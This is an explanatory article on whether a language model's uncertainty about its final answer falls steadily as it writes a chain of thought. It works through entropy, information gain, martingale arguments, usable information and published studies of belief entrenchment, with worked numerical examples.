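# Does uncertainty about the answer fall steadily as a language model reasons?

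## What does it mean to say that reasoning reduces uncertainty?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. These models usually do better on mathematics and logic problems if they write out intermediate work before they answer. Researchers call this work a chain of thought, or chain for short. It is also commonly called "reasoning", although Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that this name is disputed.

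Several papers use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to explain why chains of thought help. In their view, a chain gathers information about the answer, so uncertainty about the answer should fall as the chain gets longer. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) start from the idea that each correct step should provide "valuable and relevant information that aids in predicting the final correct outcome". According to *Think or Not?* (2025), efficient reasoning "should progressively reduce uncertainty over the answer space". In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) suggest that uncertainty should decrease gradually throughout the process, and they read Ton and colleagues as suggesting the same. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues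 (2026) summarize this earlier work's view of reasoning as "information accumulation toward the correct answer".

If this picture is right, falling uncertainty is an easy way to tell how well a chain of reasoning is going. Ton and colleagues use it to find faulty steps, and *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to predict which answers are wrong. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) uses it to stop chains when further reasoning would add nothing, and *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reward good chains during training. If the picture is wrong, these methods could flag sound steps as errors or train a model to become confident in bad answers.

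### Chains, steps and prefixes

Ton and colleagues use the small example of finding z = 2(u + v), where u = 12 and v = 13. The first step adds the numbers to get 25, and the second doubles the sum to get 50. A prefix is the question plus the steps so far, so this chain has three prefixes: the question alone, the question with the first step, and the question with both steps. In symbols, a question $q$ and steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ give the prefixes $c_k = (q, s_1, \ldots, s_k)$, with $c_0 = q$.

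Real chains seldom divide so neatly, and researchers split them in different ways. Zhao looks for labels such as "Step 1:" and, when there are none, splits the text by sentences and line breaks. Wang and colleagues split at blank lines, as does *ETR* (2026), a method for training models to write shorter chains. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts every sentence as a step. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses a second language model, GPT-4o, to divide the chain into logical steps. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) takes measurements at evenly spaced tokens, regardless of the wording.

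The choice of where to measure uncertainty can change the result. Suppose that uncertainty at four successive prefixes is 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6, so it rises once. Merging the last two steps into one leaves 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the rise disappears. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they marked by hand the places in one chain where an answer appeared. The curve for those places alone was less noisy and closer to a steady decline.

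Chains also differ with the kind of model that writes them:

- A base model has learned only to predict the next token of raw text.
- An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of instructions and suitable replies.
- A reasoning model has had training, usually by reinforcement learning or on another such model's output, to write long chains with checking and backtracking.

Wang and colleagues note that an ordinary model prompted to think step by step often writes a few hundred tokens, while reasoning models often write more than 5,000.

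### The answer distribution

At any prefix $c_k$ of its reasoning, a model has some probability of giving each possible final answer $a$. These probabilities, $p_k(a) = p(a \mid c_k)$, form the answer distribution. Researchers estimate this distribution because they can't read it directly from the chain.

One way to estimate this uncertainty is to sample answers. Zhao draws five short completions from each prefix and counts how often each answer appears; Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues draw sixteen. The method works for any answer that a program can extract and compare, but small samples give coarse estimates. Five draws can produce only seven different entropy values, so the measured entropy jumps even where the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

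The other way suits questions with a short list of possible answers. For four-option questions, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes cutting the reasoning short, prompting the model for a letter from A to D, and converting its scores for the four letters into probabilities. This removes the sampling noise but requires access to the model's scores as well as its text.

Both methods work best where answers are short and easy to check, which is partly why so much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems with numeric answers, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition-level mathematics problems. Most of the models tested on them are small or mid-sized and have open weights, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The results may not carry over to the largest systems.

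### Entropy and the gain from a step

The surprisal of an outcome $x$ is $-\log p(x)$: the less probable the outcome, the greater the surprisal. Entropy is average surprisal. Applied to the answer distribution, it gives the answer entropy at prefix $k$:

$$H_k = -\sum_a p_k(a) \log p_k(a)$$

Answer entropy is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when $m$ answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

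Two quantities describe what a single step does in a single chain. Entropy reduction measures how much more concentrated the answer distribution becomes. Correct-answer gain measures how much more probable the correct answer $y$ becomes:

$$\text{entropy reduction} = H_{k-1} - H_k$$

$$\text{correct-answer gain} = \log p_k(y) - \log p_{k-1}(y)$$

A question with four possible answers, each at probability 0.25, has an answer entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.386 nats. If a reasoning step moves the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy drops to 0.940 nats. The entropy reduction is 0.446 nats whichever answer is correct, because entropy is computed from the probabilities alone. The correct-answer gain, however, is $\log(0.7/0.25)$, or +1.03 nats, if the favoured answer is correct, and $\log(0.1/0.25)$, or −0.92 nats, if one of the other three is.

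Entropy can also rise when the correct answer becomes more probable. Suppose the favoured answer is wrong and the next step moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with the correct answer now tied for most probable. Entropy rises by 0.25 nats, although the correct answer is four times as probable as before. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues remark that neither quantity determines the sign of the other.

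Information gain, as Ton and colleagues define it, is a statement about many chains at once. It rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains in $Y$, on average, once $X$ is known. The information gain of step $k$ is the mutual information between that step and the correct answer $Y$, given everything before it:

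$$I(Y; S_k \mid C_{k-1}) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid C_k)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid C_{k-1})] \geq 0$$

The capital letters mark quantities that vary from chain to chain, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and chains. Information gain is the average correct-answer gain, provided that the probabilities in the formula match the true frequencies. In the four-answer example, suppose the favoured answer is correct in 70% of such cases. The average gain is then 0.7 × 1.03 − 0.3 × 0.92, or 0.446 nats, which is positive even though the step made the correct answer less probable in 30% of chains.

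Published papers do not use these names consistently. The table applies several published definitions of "information gain" to the step that changes the probabilities of the four answers from 0.25 each to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. All values are in nats except those in the last row.

| Source | What "information gain" denotes | If the favoured answer is correct | If another answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
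| Ton and colleagues, version for a single chain | Rise in the log probability of the correct answer | +1.03 | −0.92 |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | The same | +1.03 | −0.92 |
| Kim and colleagues | Fall in answer entropy | +0.446 | +0.446 |
| *Think or Not?* | Fall in answer entropy | +0.446 | +0.446 |
| *Think or Not?*, "targeted" version | Fall in the log probability of the correct answer | −1.03 | +0.92 |
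| *Think Less, Know More* | Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answer distribution from the old | +0.446 | +0.446 |
| *Knowledge or Reasoning?* | Change in the perplexity of the correct answer (for a one-token answer, 1 divided by its probability) | from 4 to 1.43 | from 4 to 10 |

The formula for the "targeted" gain in *Think or Not?*, as written, gives a positive value when a step makes the correct answer less likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p_k(a) \log [p_k(a)/p_{k-1}(a)]$, measures how far the distribution has moved in any direction. It equals the entropy reduction here only because the four answers started out equally likely. If a later step shifted the 0.7 from one answer to another, entropy would not change, but the divergence would be 1.17 nats.

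### Uncertainty about the next token

Answer entropy is easy to confuse with token entropy, the entropy of the model's prediction of the next token:

$$h_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before position $t$. A model that is certain to answer 50 may still be evenly split between starting its next sentence with "So" and with "Therefore", in which case token entropy is high and answer entropy is zero. Halfway through a long word, token entropy is low because the next token is obvious, but answer entropy can still be high. In the chains that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examines, most tokens have low entropy, and the few with the highest entropy tend to occur between one part of the reasoning and the next.

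Token entropy is easy to record, which makes it a convenient substitute for answer entropy. Wei and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty about the final answer, but they use "uncertainty reduction" to mean a fall in average token entropy between steps. *ETR* also uses next-token entropy to measure uncertainty at each step. Wang and colleagues found that token entropy within the chain of reasoning is much noisier than the measure they prefer, and that its relation to accuracy is unclear. That measure is the entropy of the first token after the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It is closer to answer entropy, but it cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

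Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the model answer after every step and average the token entropy over that answer. This average, too, only approximates the entropy of the answer. If the model has two equally likely answers, each ten tokens long, that differ in one token, the answer entropy is 0.693 nats but the average token entropy is 0.069 nats.

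### The answer now and the answer later

"The model's answer" is also ambiguous. It can mean the elicited answer, which the model gives if made to stop now, or the eventual answer, which it gives if left to finish. Researchers obtain the elicited answer by cutting the chain and adding either a marker that ends the reasoning or a phrase such as the one in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025): "I have thought long enough. Now let me conclude: the final answer is". Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate the distribution of the eventual answer by letting the model continue from the same prefix many times and recording its final answers. Zhao's completions, capped at 150 tokens, fall between the two because they leave room for a little more reasoning.

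These two distributions can behave differently along the same chain. Suppose a model cannot guess the answer to a long sum but always works it out correctly. The entropy of its eventual answer is zero throughout, because that answer is certain from the start. The entropy of its elicited answer stays high until the sum is nearly done. A fall in elicited-answer entropy may therefore show only that the model has done a calculation it was always going to do, whereas a fall in eventual-answer entropy means that the chain has settled something that could have turned out differently.

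The elicited answer often matches the final one early in the reasoning. Datta and colleagues elicited an answer after each sentence from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and found that the answer changed in only 32% of queries. But early answers can also differ from the final one. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports answers elicited every 2,048 tokens and looks for the point where a chain of thought first states its final answer and gives no other answer afterwards. Before that point, 65–86% of elicited answers agreed with the final one, compared with 93–100% after it.

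### Three claims in one

"Reasoning reduces uncertainty" can now be split into three claims.

The first is that uncertainty falls at every step, or at least never rises. Zhao calls a chain monotone if $H_{k+1} \leq H_k + \varepsilon$ at every step, with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 nats. Zhao claims only that monotone chains should be right more often, not that all chains are monotone.

The second is that uncertainty falls gradually along the chain. Xu and colleagues agree that reasoning reduces uncertainty but reject this part. They describe two phases with an abrupt change between them, "rather than a gradual progression".

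The third is that a model growing more certain is, at least on average, moving towards the right answer. Ton and colleagues count only information about the correct answer, and they expect it only from correct steps. Definitions based on answer entropy don't take correctness into account, so they need separate evidence that growing certainty goes with correctness.

A chain can satisfy any one of these claims and fail the others. If answer entropy runs 1.39, 1.39, 1.39, 0, 0, it never rises, but it falls in a single step. If it runs 1.39, 1.10, 1.15, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10, it falls fairly gradually but rises once. Either chain could end with low entropy and a wrong answer.

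## Must uncertainty fall at every step, or only on average?

Uncertainty has to fall only on average, and only under some measures. This claim rests on a standard theorem of information theory, that learning the value of one variable cannot, on average, increase the entropy of another. Uncertainty can still rise within a single chain of reasoning. The theorem also requires a condition that the elicited answer, unlike the eventual answer, may not meet.

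### Why the average falls

Suppose a chain has reached some prefix, and answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$. Several next steps are possible. Step $s$ occurs with probability $w(s)$ and changes the answer's probability to $p(a \mid s)$. By the law of total probability, the present probability is the average of the possible next ones:

$$p(a) = \sum_s w(s)\, p(a \mid s)$$

The proof also uses the shape of the function $f(x) = -x \log x$, which gives one answer's contribution to the entropy. Its graph curves downwards, so the average of $f$ at several points never exceeds $f$ at the average of those points. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives:

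$$\sum_s w(s)\, f(p(a \mid s)) \leq f\Big(\sum_s w(s)\, p(a \mid s)\Big) = f(p(a))$$

Summing this inequality over all the answers gives the expected entropy after the step on the left and the entropy before it on the right, so expected entropy cannot rise. It stays the same only if no possible step changes the probability of any answer.

Uncertainty can rise in a single chain of reasoning even when it falls on average. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so that entropy is 0.325 nats, and then checks the favoured answer. With probability 0.8, the check confirms that answer and entropy drops to zero. With probability 0.2, the check finds a problem that leaves each answer at 0.5, and entropy rises to 0.693 nats. The favoured answer's average probability after the check is the same as before, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Expected entropy falls to 0.139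 nats, even though entropy more than doubles in one chain in five.

Entropy can even rise more often than it falls. Suppose instead that the check confirms the first answer with certainty 20% of the time and otherwise lowers that answer's probability slightly, to 0.875. Entropy then rises to 0.377 nats in four chains out of five, but expected entropy still falls to 0.301 nats.

In practice, a single chain of reasoning can also end up far from the average. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, questions such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they sampled several chains of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in probability within a case came from differences between the chains.

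The theorem also leaves the timing open. The expected fall could be spread evenly along the chain or come all at one step.

### Forecasts of the eventual answer

The proof needs the present probability to equal the average of the next ones. The eventual answer satisfies this condition by definition. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define its distribution at a prefix by averaging over every way in which the model might continue from there. Every continuation begins with some next step, so grouping the continuations by that step gives:

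$$p_k(a) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid c_k)\, \Pr(A = a \mid c_k, s) = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1}(a) \mid c_k\,]$$

Here $A$ is the eventual answer. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale, which means that the expected next forecast always equals the current one. If the forecast for some answer is 60%, the next forecast may be higher or lower, but it will average 60%, because the current forecast already includes any predictable change. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves the same for the probability that the final answer will be correct. The result holds whether further reasoning helps or hurts the model.

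Jensen's inequality then applies at every prefix, so the entropy of the eventual answer falls or stays level in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{k+1} \mid c_k] \leq H_k$$

This also limits large rises. By Ville's inequality, which applies to non-negative quantities that do not rise in expectation, at most half of the chains that continue from a prefix can ever reach twice the prefix's entropy.

The martingale property also restricts how smoothly uncertainty can fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, use an identity from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. It replaces entropy with another measure of uncertainty, $u_k = 1 - \sum_a p_k(a)^2$, which is the chance that two independent draws from the answer distribution differ. For any martingale,

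$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)\big)^2 \,\Big|\, c_k\Big] = u_k - \mathbb{E}[u_{k+1} \mid c_k]$$

The expected squared movement of the forecast equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example with answers at 0.9 and 0.1, both are 0.08.

Suppose two answers are equally likely, so $u$ is 0.5, and no step changes either probability by more than 0.05. The squared movement is then at most 0.005 per step, so the forecast needs at least 100 steps, on average, to reach certainty. Moving in a straight line would take ten. The extra steps come from reversals, and moving back towards 0.5 raises entropy. With two possible answers, then, if the steps are small, uncertainty about the eventual answer must rise at some point in some chains. It can avoid rising in every chain only if some chains jump from favouring one answer to favouring the other.

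These guarantees hold only if the forecast and the chain use the same sampling procedure, including the same temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and the same token limit. Zhao's completions don't meet this condition because they are capped at 150 tokens. They estimate which answer the model would reach within 150 tokens of the current prefix, so the quantity they estimate changes as the chain grows.

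Sampling error can also make the estimated entropy rise when the true entropy has not. For example, if two answers each have probability 0.5 at two consecutive prefixes, and a researcher estimates entropy from five sampled answers at each prefix, the second estimate will exceed the first about 25% of the time. A measured rise in one chain is therefore weak evidence that the model became less certain.

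### The elicited answer follows no such law

Stopping a model's reasoning at two different points and making it answer amounts to giving it two different prompts. Its answer probabilities at the earlier point need not equal the average of its answer probabilities at the later point, taken over all the ways the reasoning could continue.

Average uncertainty can rise on a trick question. Suppose a model made to answer at once gives the obvious wrong answer with probability 0.95. After a sentence of reasoning, every chain of reasoning has identified the trick, and the model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. The entropy of the elicited answer rises from 0.199 to 0.693 nats in every chain, so the average rises too.

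If the probability that the elicited answer is correct were a martingale, its average would never change, so a model that was right 30% of the time without reasoning would still be right 30% of the time after it. Zhou and colleagues divide each change in this probability into a predictable part, which they call drift, and an unpredictable part that averages zero. Reasoning improves the answer on average only if the drift is positive overall.

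Most early-stopping methods measure something close to the elicited answer. If its entropy falls steadily, that is an empirical finding about a particular model, prompt and set of questions. The theorem about conditioning does not predict such a fall.

### The correct answer's expected logarithm

The martingale property has a less familiar consequence. Take a single question with correct answer $y$. The forecast $p_k(y)$ is a martingale like the forecast for any other answer. The logarithm also curves downwards, so Jensen's inequality gives:

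$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_{k+1}(y) \mid c_k] \leq \log \mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1}(y) \mid c_k\,] = \log p_k(y)$$

The expected correct-answer gain of a step is therefore zero or negative, however good the model is. In the earlier example, the two answers start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first is correct, the gain is +0.105 nats in the 80% of chains that settle on it and −0.588 nats in the other 20%, an average of −0.033 nats. If the second is correct, its probability falls to zero in 80% of chains, so the average gain is minus infinity.

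The same happens to any model that sometimes fails. By the end of a chain, the forecast for the correct answer is either 1 or 0, so a single failure in a thousand chains makes the average logarithm infinitely negative. Anyone who estimates this average from samples has to replace the zeros or leave them out, and the result depends on that choice.

This seems to contradict the fact that information gain, which is an average correct-answer gain, is never negative. The difference lies in what each average covers. Information gain treats the correct answer as uncertain and uses its true conditional distribution given the chain. Suppose the probabilities in the example match the true frequencies across many similar questions. There are then three kinds of case:

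| What the step does | Correct answer | Share of cases | Correct-answer gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on the first answer | First | 80% | +0.105 |
| Leaves the answers at 0.5 each | First | 10% | −0.588 |
| Leaves the answers at 0.5 each | Second | 10% | +1.609 |

The average is +0.186 nats, exactly the expected fall in entropy. It is positive because the model never settles on the first answer when the second is correct. In the calculation for a single question, by contrast, the model settles on the first answer in 80% of chains, whichever answer is correct.

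Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, treat the general case of a statistician who updates the probability of a hypothesis as data arrive. The probability is a martingale, meaning that it stays the same on average over the data the statistician expects. If the hypothesis is true, though, the probability rises or stays level on average at each observation. *Posterior Probabilities: Dominance and Optimism* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who does not know the true state and expects her probability for it to stay the same on average after the next signal, and Carroll, who knows the true state and expects Alice's probability for it to go up.

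Hart and Rinott show that with three or more hypotheses, the expected probability that an ideal statistician assigns to a particular false one can rise and fall many times as data accumulate, even when the data are just coin tosses.

The steps in a reasoning chain resemble data from the true hypothesis only if what the model writes depends on the correct answer, as the result of a sound calculation does. In mathematics, the question already determines the answer, so accounts that treat steps as data need a concept such as usable information, which measures how much a predictor with limited computing power can extract.

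The average gain can still be positive over selected steps. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, requires the correct answer to gain on average only over steps that lower entropy. In the example where the first answer is correct, the correct answer gains an average of 0.105 nats over those steps, although its average over all steps is −0.033. The requirement is an added assumption because, as the paper also proves, entropy can fall while the correct answer loses probability.

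### Do models' beliefs behave like martingales?

The forecast of the eventual answer is a martingale by construction, so any measured departure from one is sampling error. Researchers have instead tested the beliefs a model expresses as it reasons. The beliefs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, should also form a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

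$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It is zero for a martingale, because the present belief then does not help predict the direction of the next change. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to go higher and low beliefs lower, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the next change is on average 0.05 higher for a belief of 0.8 than for a belief of 0.3.

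They tested six models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading each chain and assigning a probability after every step. The table gives the scores per step for chains written without a special system prompt. Every score except GPT-4o's on forecasting differs significantly from zero.

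| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

He et al. also ran the chains with a prompt that encouraged self-criticism and with one that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. Across all three conditions, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from paper-acceptance chains in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

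On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate final predictions. He et al. could not show the same for paper acceptance, and they attribute this to noise in the conferences' decisions.

These scores rely on a judge instructed to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so they describe how the text would sway a reader. The model's own answer probabilities may move differently. Beliefs could also score zero without forming a martingale. If every belief rose by 0.05 regardless of its starting value, the slope would be zero even though the changes were perfectly predictable.

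Akke and colleagues identify another problem, which is that random errors in the judge's readings push the slope below zero. If the judge reads one belief too high, the next change in belief looks too low. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035, while a corrected version was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Independent errors therefore cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made them too small.

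With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found the opposite failure in five frontier models. The models repeatedly chose batches of simulated laboratory experiments and saw the results before choosing again. Their beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the scores were negative at every step, which suggests they over-reacted to new data. These models received new results between measurements, while the model in the other study had only its own reasoning to respond to.

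Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, read the probabilities directly from the model's scores for each option, so they don't need a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. For a martingale, each option's average probability over many such runs would stay constant from one answer to the next. On a question from the CommonsenseQA benchmark, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The model had received no new evidence and done no new reasoning, so the drift was a response to the prompt and the model's own earlier answers.

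Starting each run with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. It also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50% to 78%, the same as asking the question once in the ordinary way. But calibration got worse, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian beliefs but does not guarantee good calibration. Their main tests cover two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and they describe their results on longer written solutions as preliminary.

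*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all with only pre-training, and found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given new evidence.

Entrenchment is the most troublesome failure for the idea of a steady decline because it can produce one without any evidence. Suppose a belief starts at 0.7 and each step moves it away from 0.5 by a tenth of its current distance, which corresponds to a Martingale Score of 0.1. After five steps it stands at 0.82. Entropy has fallen at every step, from 0.611 to 0.468 nats, even if the reasoning only repeated the initial opinion. By the identity for martingales, the fall in $u$ should equal the sum of the squared movements on average, but here $u$ has fallen by 0.128 and the squared movements add up to only 0.006. If the same pattern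 appears across many chains, the beliefs are moving in a predictable direction.

Predictable movement is not always a fault. The entropy of a model's elicited answer may fall as smoothly when the model is working through a long sum as when it is becoming entrenched in an opinion. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

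## How can text the model writes itself add information about the answer?

The text a model writes can put what the question already implies into a form that a predictor of limited ability can use. It adds no information in Shannon's sense, at least about the correct answer to a mathematics question. The question already determines that answer, and the model writes from the question and random sampling, without consulting anything else. Whether uncertainty falls as the model writes, and how smoothly, depends on the predictor.

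### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information. Computing on some data $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with another variable $Y$. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X); Y) \leq I(X; Y)$$

Adding random numbers to the computation makes no difference if they are independent of $Y$. A chain $S$ is a function of the question $Q$ and the random numbers used in sampling, so given the question, it has no mutual information with the correct answer:

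$$I(Y; S \mid Q) = 0$$

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) studies a model that tries to diagnose a pupil's misconception in algebra. It proves that the entropy of the true misconception stays the same however long the model reasons, unless the model receives something new from the pupil. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which studies what language agents must remember about their permissions, applies the same argument to passes of reflection and to any number of repeated samples.

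In mathematics, the question already determines the answer, so there is no entropy for reasoning to remove. Ton and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two random integers below 100,000, $x$ and $y$, and asked it to compute $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x + 2y$. Because the prompt states both numbers, only one answer is possible and its Shannon entropy is zero from the start. Each step's information gain, as they define it, should therefore be zero, but they report gains of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. These figures come from a separately trained model that was uncertain about the answer even though the prompt determined it. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) similarly defines a chain's value as mutual information with the correct answer, given the question, but estimates it from a model's own output probabilities.

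The chain of thought does carry Shannon information about the model's eventual answer, because sampling helps decide what that answer will be. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The entropy of its eventual answer is 0.611 nats at the start of the chain and zero at the end. The information gained is about how the model's random choices turned out.

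This distinction matters for a theorem by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues. They argue that human-written solutions narrow down the answer as they unfold, and prove that a model that matches its training data closely enough inherits this property. The theorem assumes that solutions in the data carry information about the answer beyond what the question gives. If each question in the data always appears with the same answer, the solutions carry no such information and the theorem does not apply.

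Questions of fact are less clear-cut than mathematical ones. A chain of thought that states a fact from the model's training data can give an outside reader Shannon information that the question lacks, although the fact was already stored in the model's weights.

### Usable information

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe the puzzle as a paradox. Deterministic processing cannot add information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms alone, and the program AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level from little more than their rules. They attribute the paradox to standard information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

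*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. Its main example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. In practice, a reader can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it helps a great deal.

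Their definition starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input ($\varnothing$), and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every possible outcome $y$. The conditional entropy relative to the family is the lowest average surprisal that any of its rules can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

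Usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which the input lowers this figure:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible rule, both quantities equal their Shannon counterparts. The notation has an arrow because usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction, as some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, although richer families need more data.

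Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to several inputs, which makes it possible to define the usable information in one step given the prefix before it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S_k \to Y \mid C_{k-1}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C_{k-1}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C_k)$$

This is an average correct-answer gain, with probabilities from the best rule available at each prefix. Researchers soon applied the idea to written reasoning. *REV* (2022) measures how much information an explanation adds beyond a vacuous one that leads to the same answer, and *ReCEval* (2023) scores the individual steps of a chain.

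Xu, Zhao and colleagues say that creating usable information violates the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say that it does not, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

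The theory also explains how a model can benefit from its own text. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, all the computation for its answer must fit within that limit. Writing out an intermediate result first lets later computation start from that result.

### One chain, four readers

The $3x + 2y$ example shows how much depends on the reader, meaning whatever predicts the answer from the text. To keep the numbers small, let $x$ and $y$ each be 1 or 2 with equal probability. The answer is then 5, 7, 8 or 10, all equally likely, and a reader that can't use the question at all has an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.386 nats. Four readers with different abilities see the same correct chain:

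- The first can multiply and add.
- The second can add but not multiply. It treats the answer as a sum of two products, takes each product from the text if it is there, and otherwise gives its two possible values equal probability.
- The third can also add but not multiply, and it can't work with a missing product. It either adds two numbers in the text and commits to the result, or gives all four answers equal probability.
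- The fourth can only copy a number from the text or give all four answers equal probability.

The table shows the entropy for each reader, in nats, as the chain grows.

| Reader | Question only | After $3x$ | After $2y$ | After $3x + 2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies and adds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds, and allows for a missing product | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds two numbers in the text | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
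| Copies | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

For the first reader, the chain contains no usable information. For the second, uncertainty falls in two equal stages. For the third and fourth, it falls all at once, but at different steps. So whether uncertainty falls gradually or suddenly over the same text depends partly on the reader.

A larger family can never have higher entropy at a given prefix than a smaller one, because it includes all the smaller family's rules. But it can gain more or less from a step than the smaller family does. At the first step, the second reader gains more than the first, which has no uncertainty left, and more than the third, which can't yet use the text.

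This makes a small gain harder to interpret. Ton and colleagues attribute the small gain at the last step (0.027) to mistakes, since Llama-3-8B computes $3x + 2y$ correctly only 42% of the time. But a reader that can add would gain little from that step even if the sum were always right, because both terms are already in the text.

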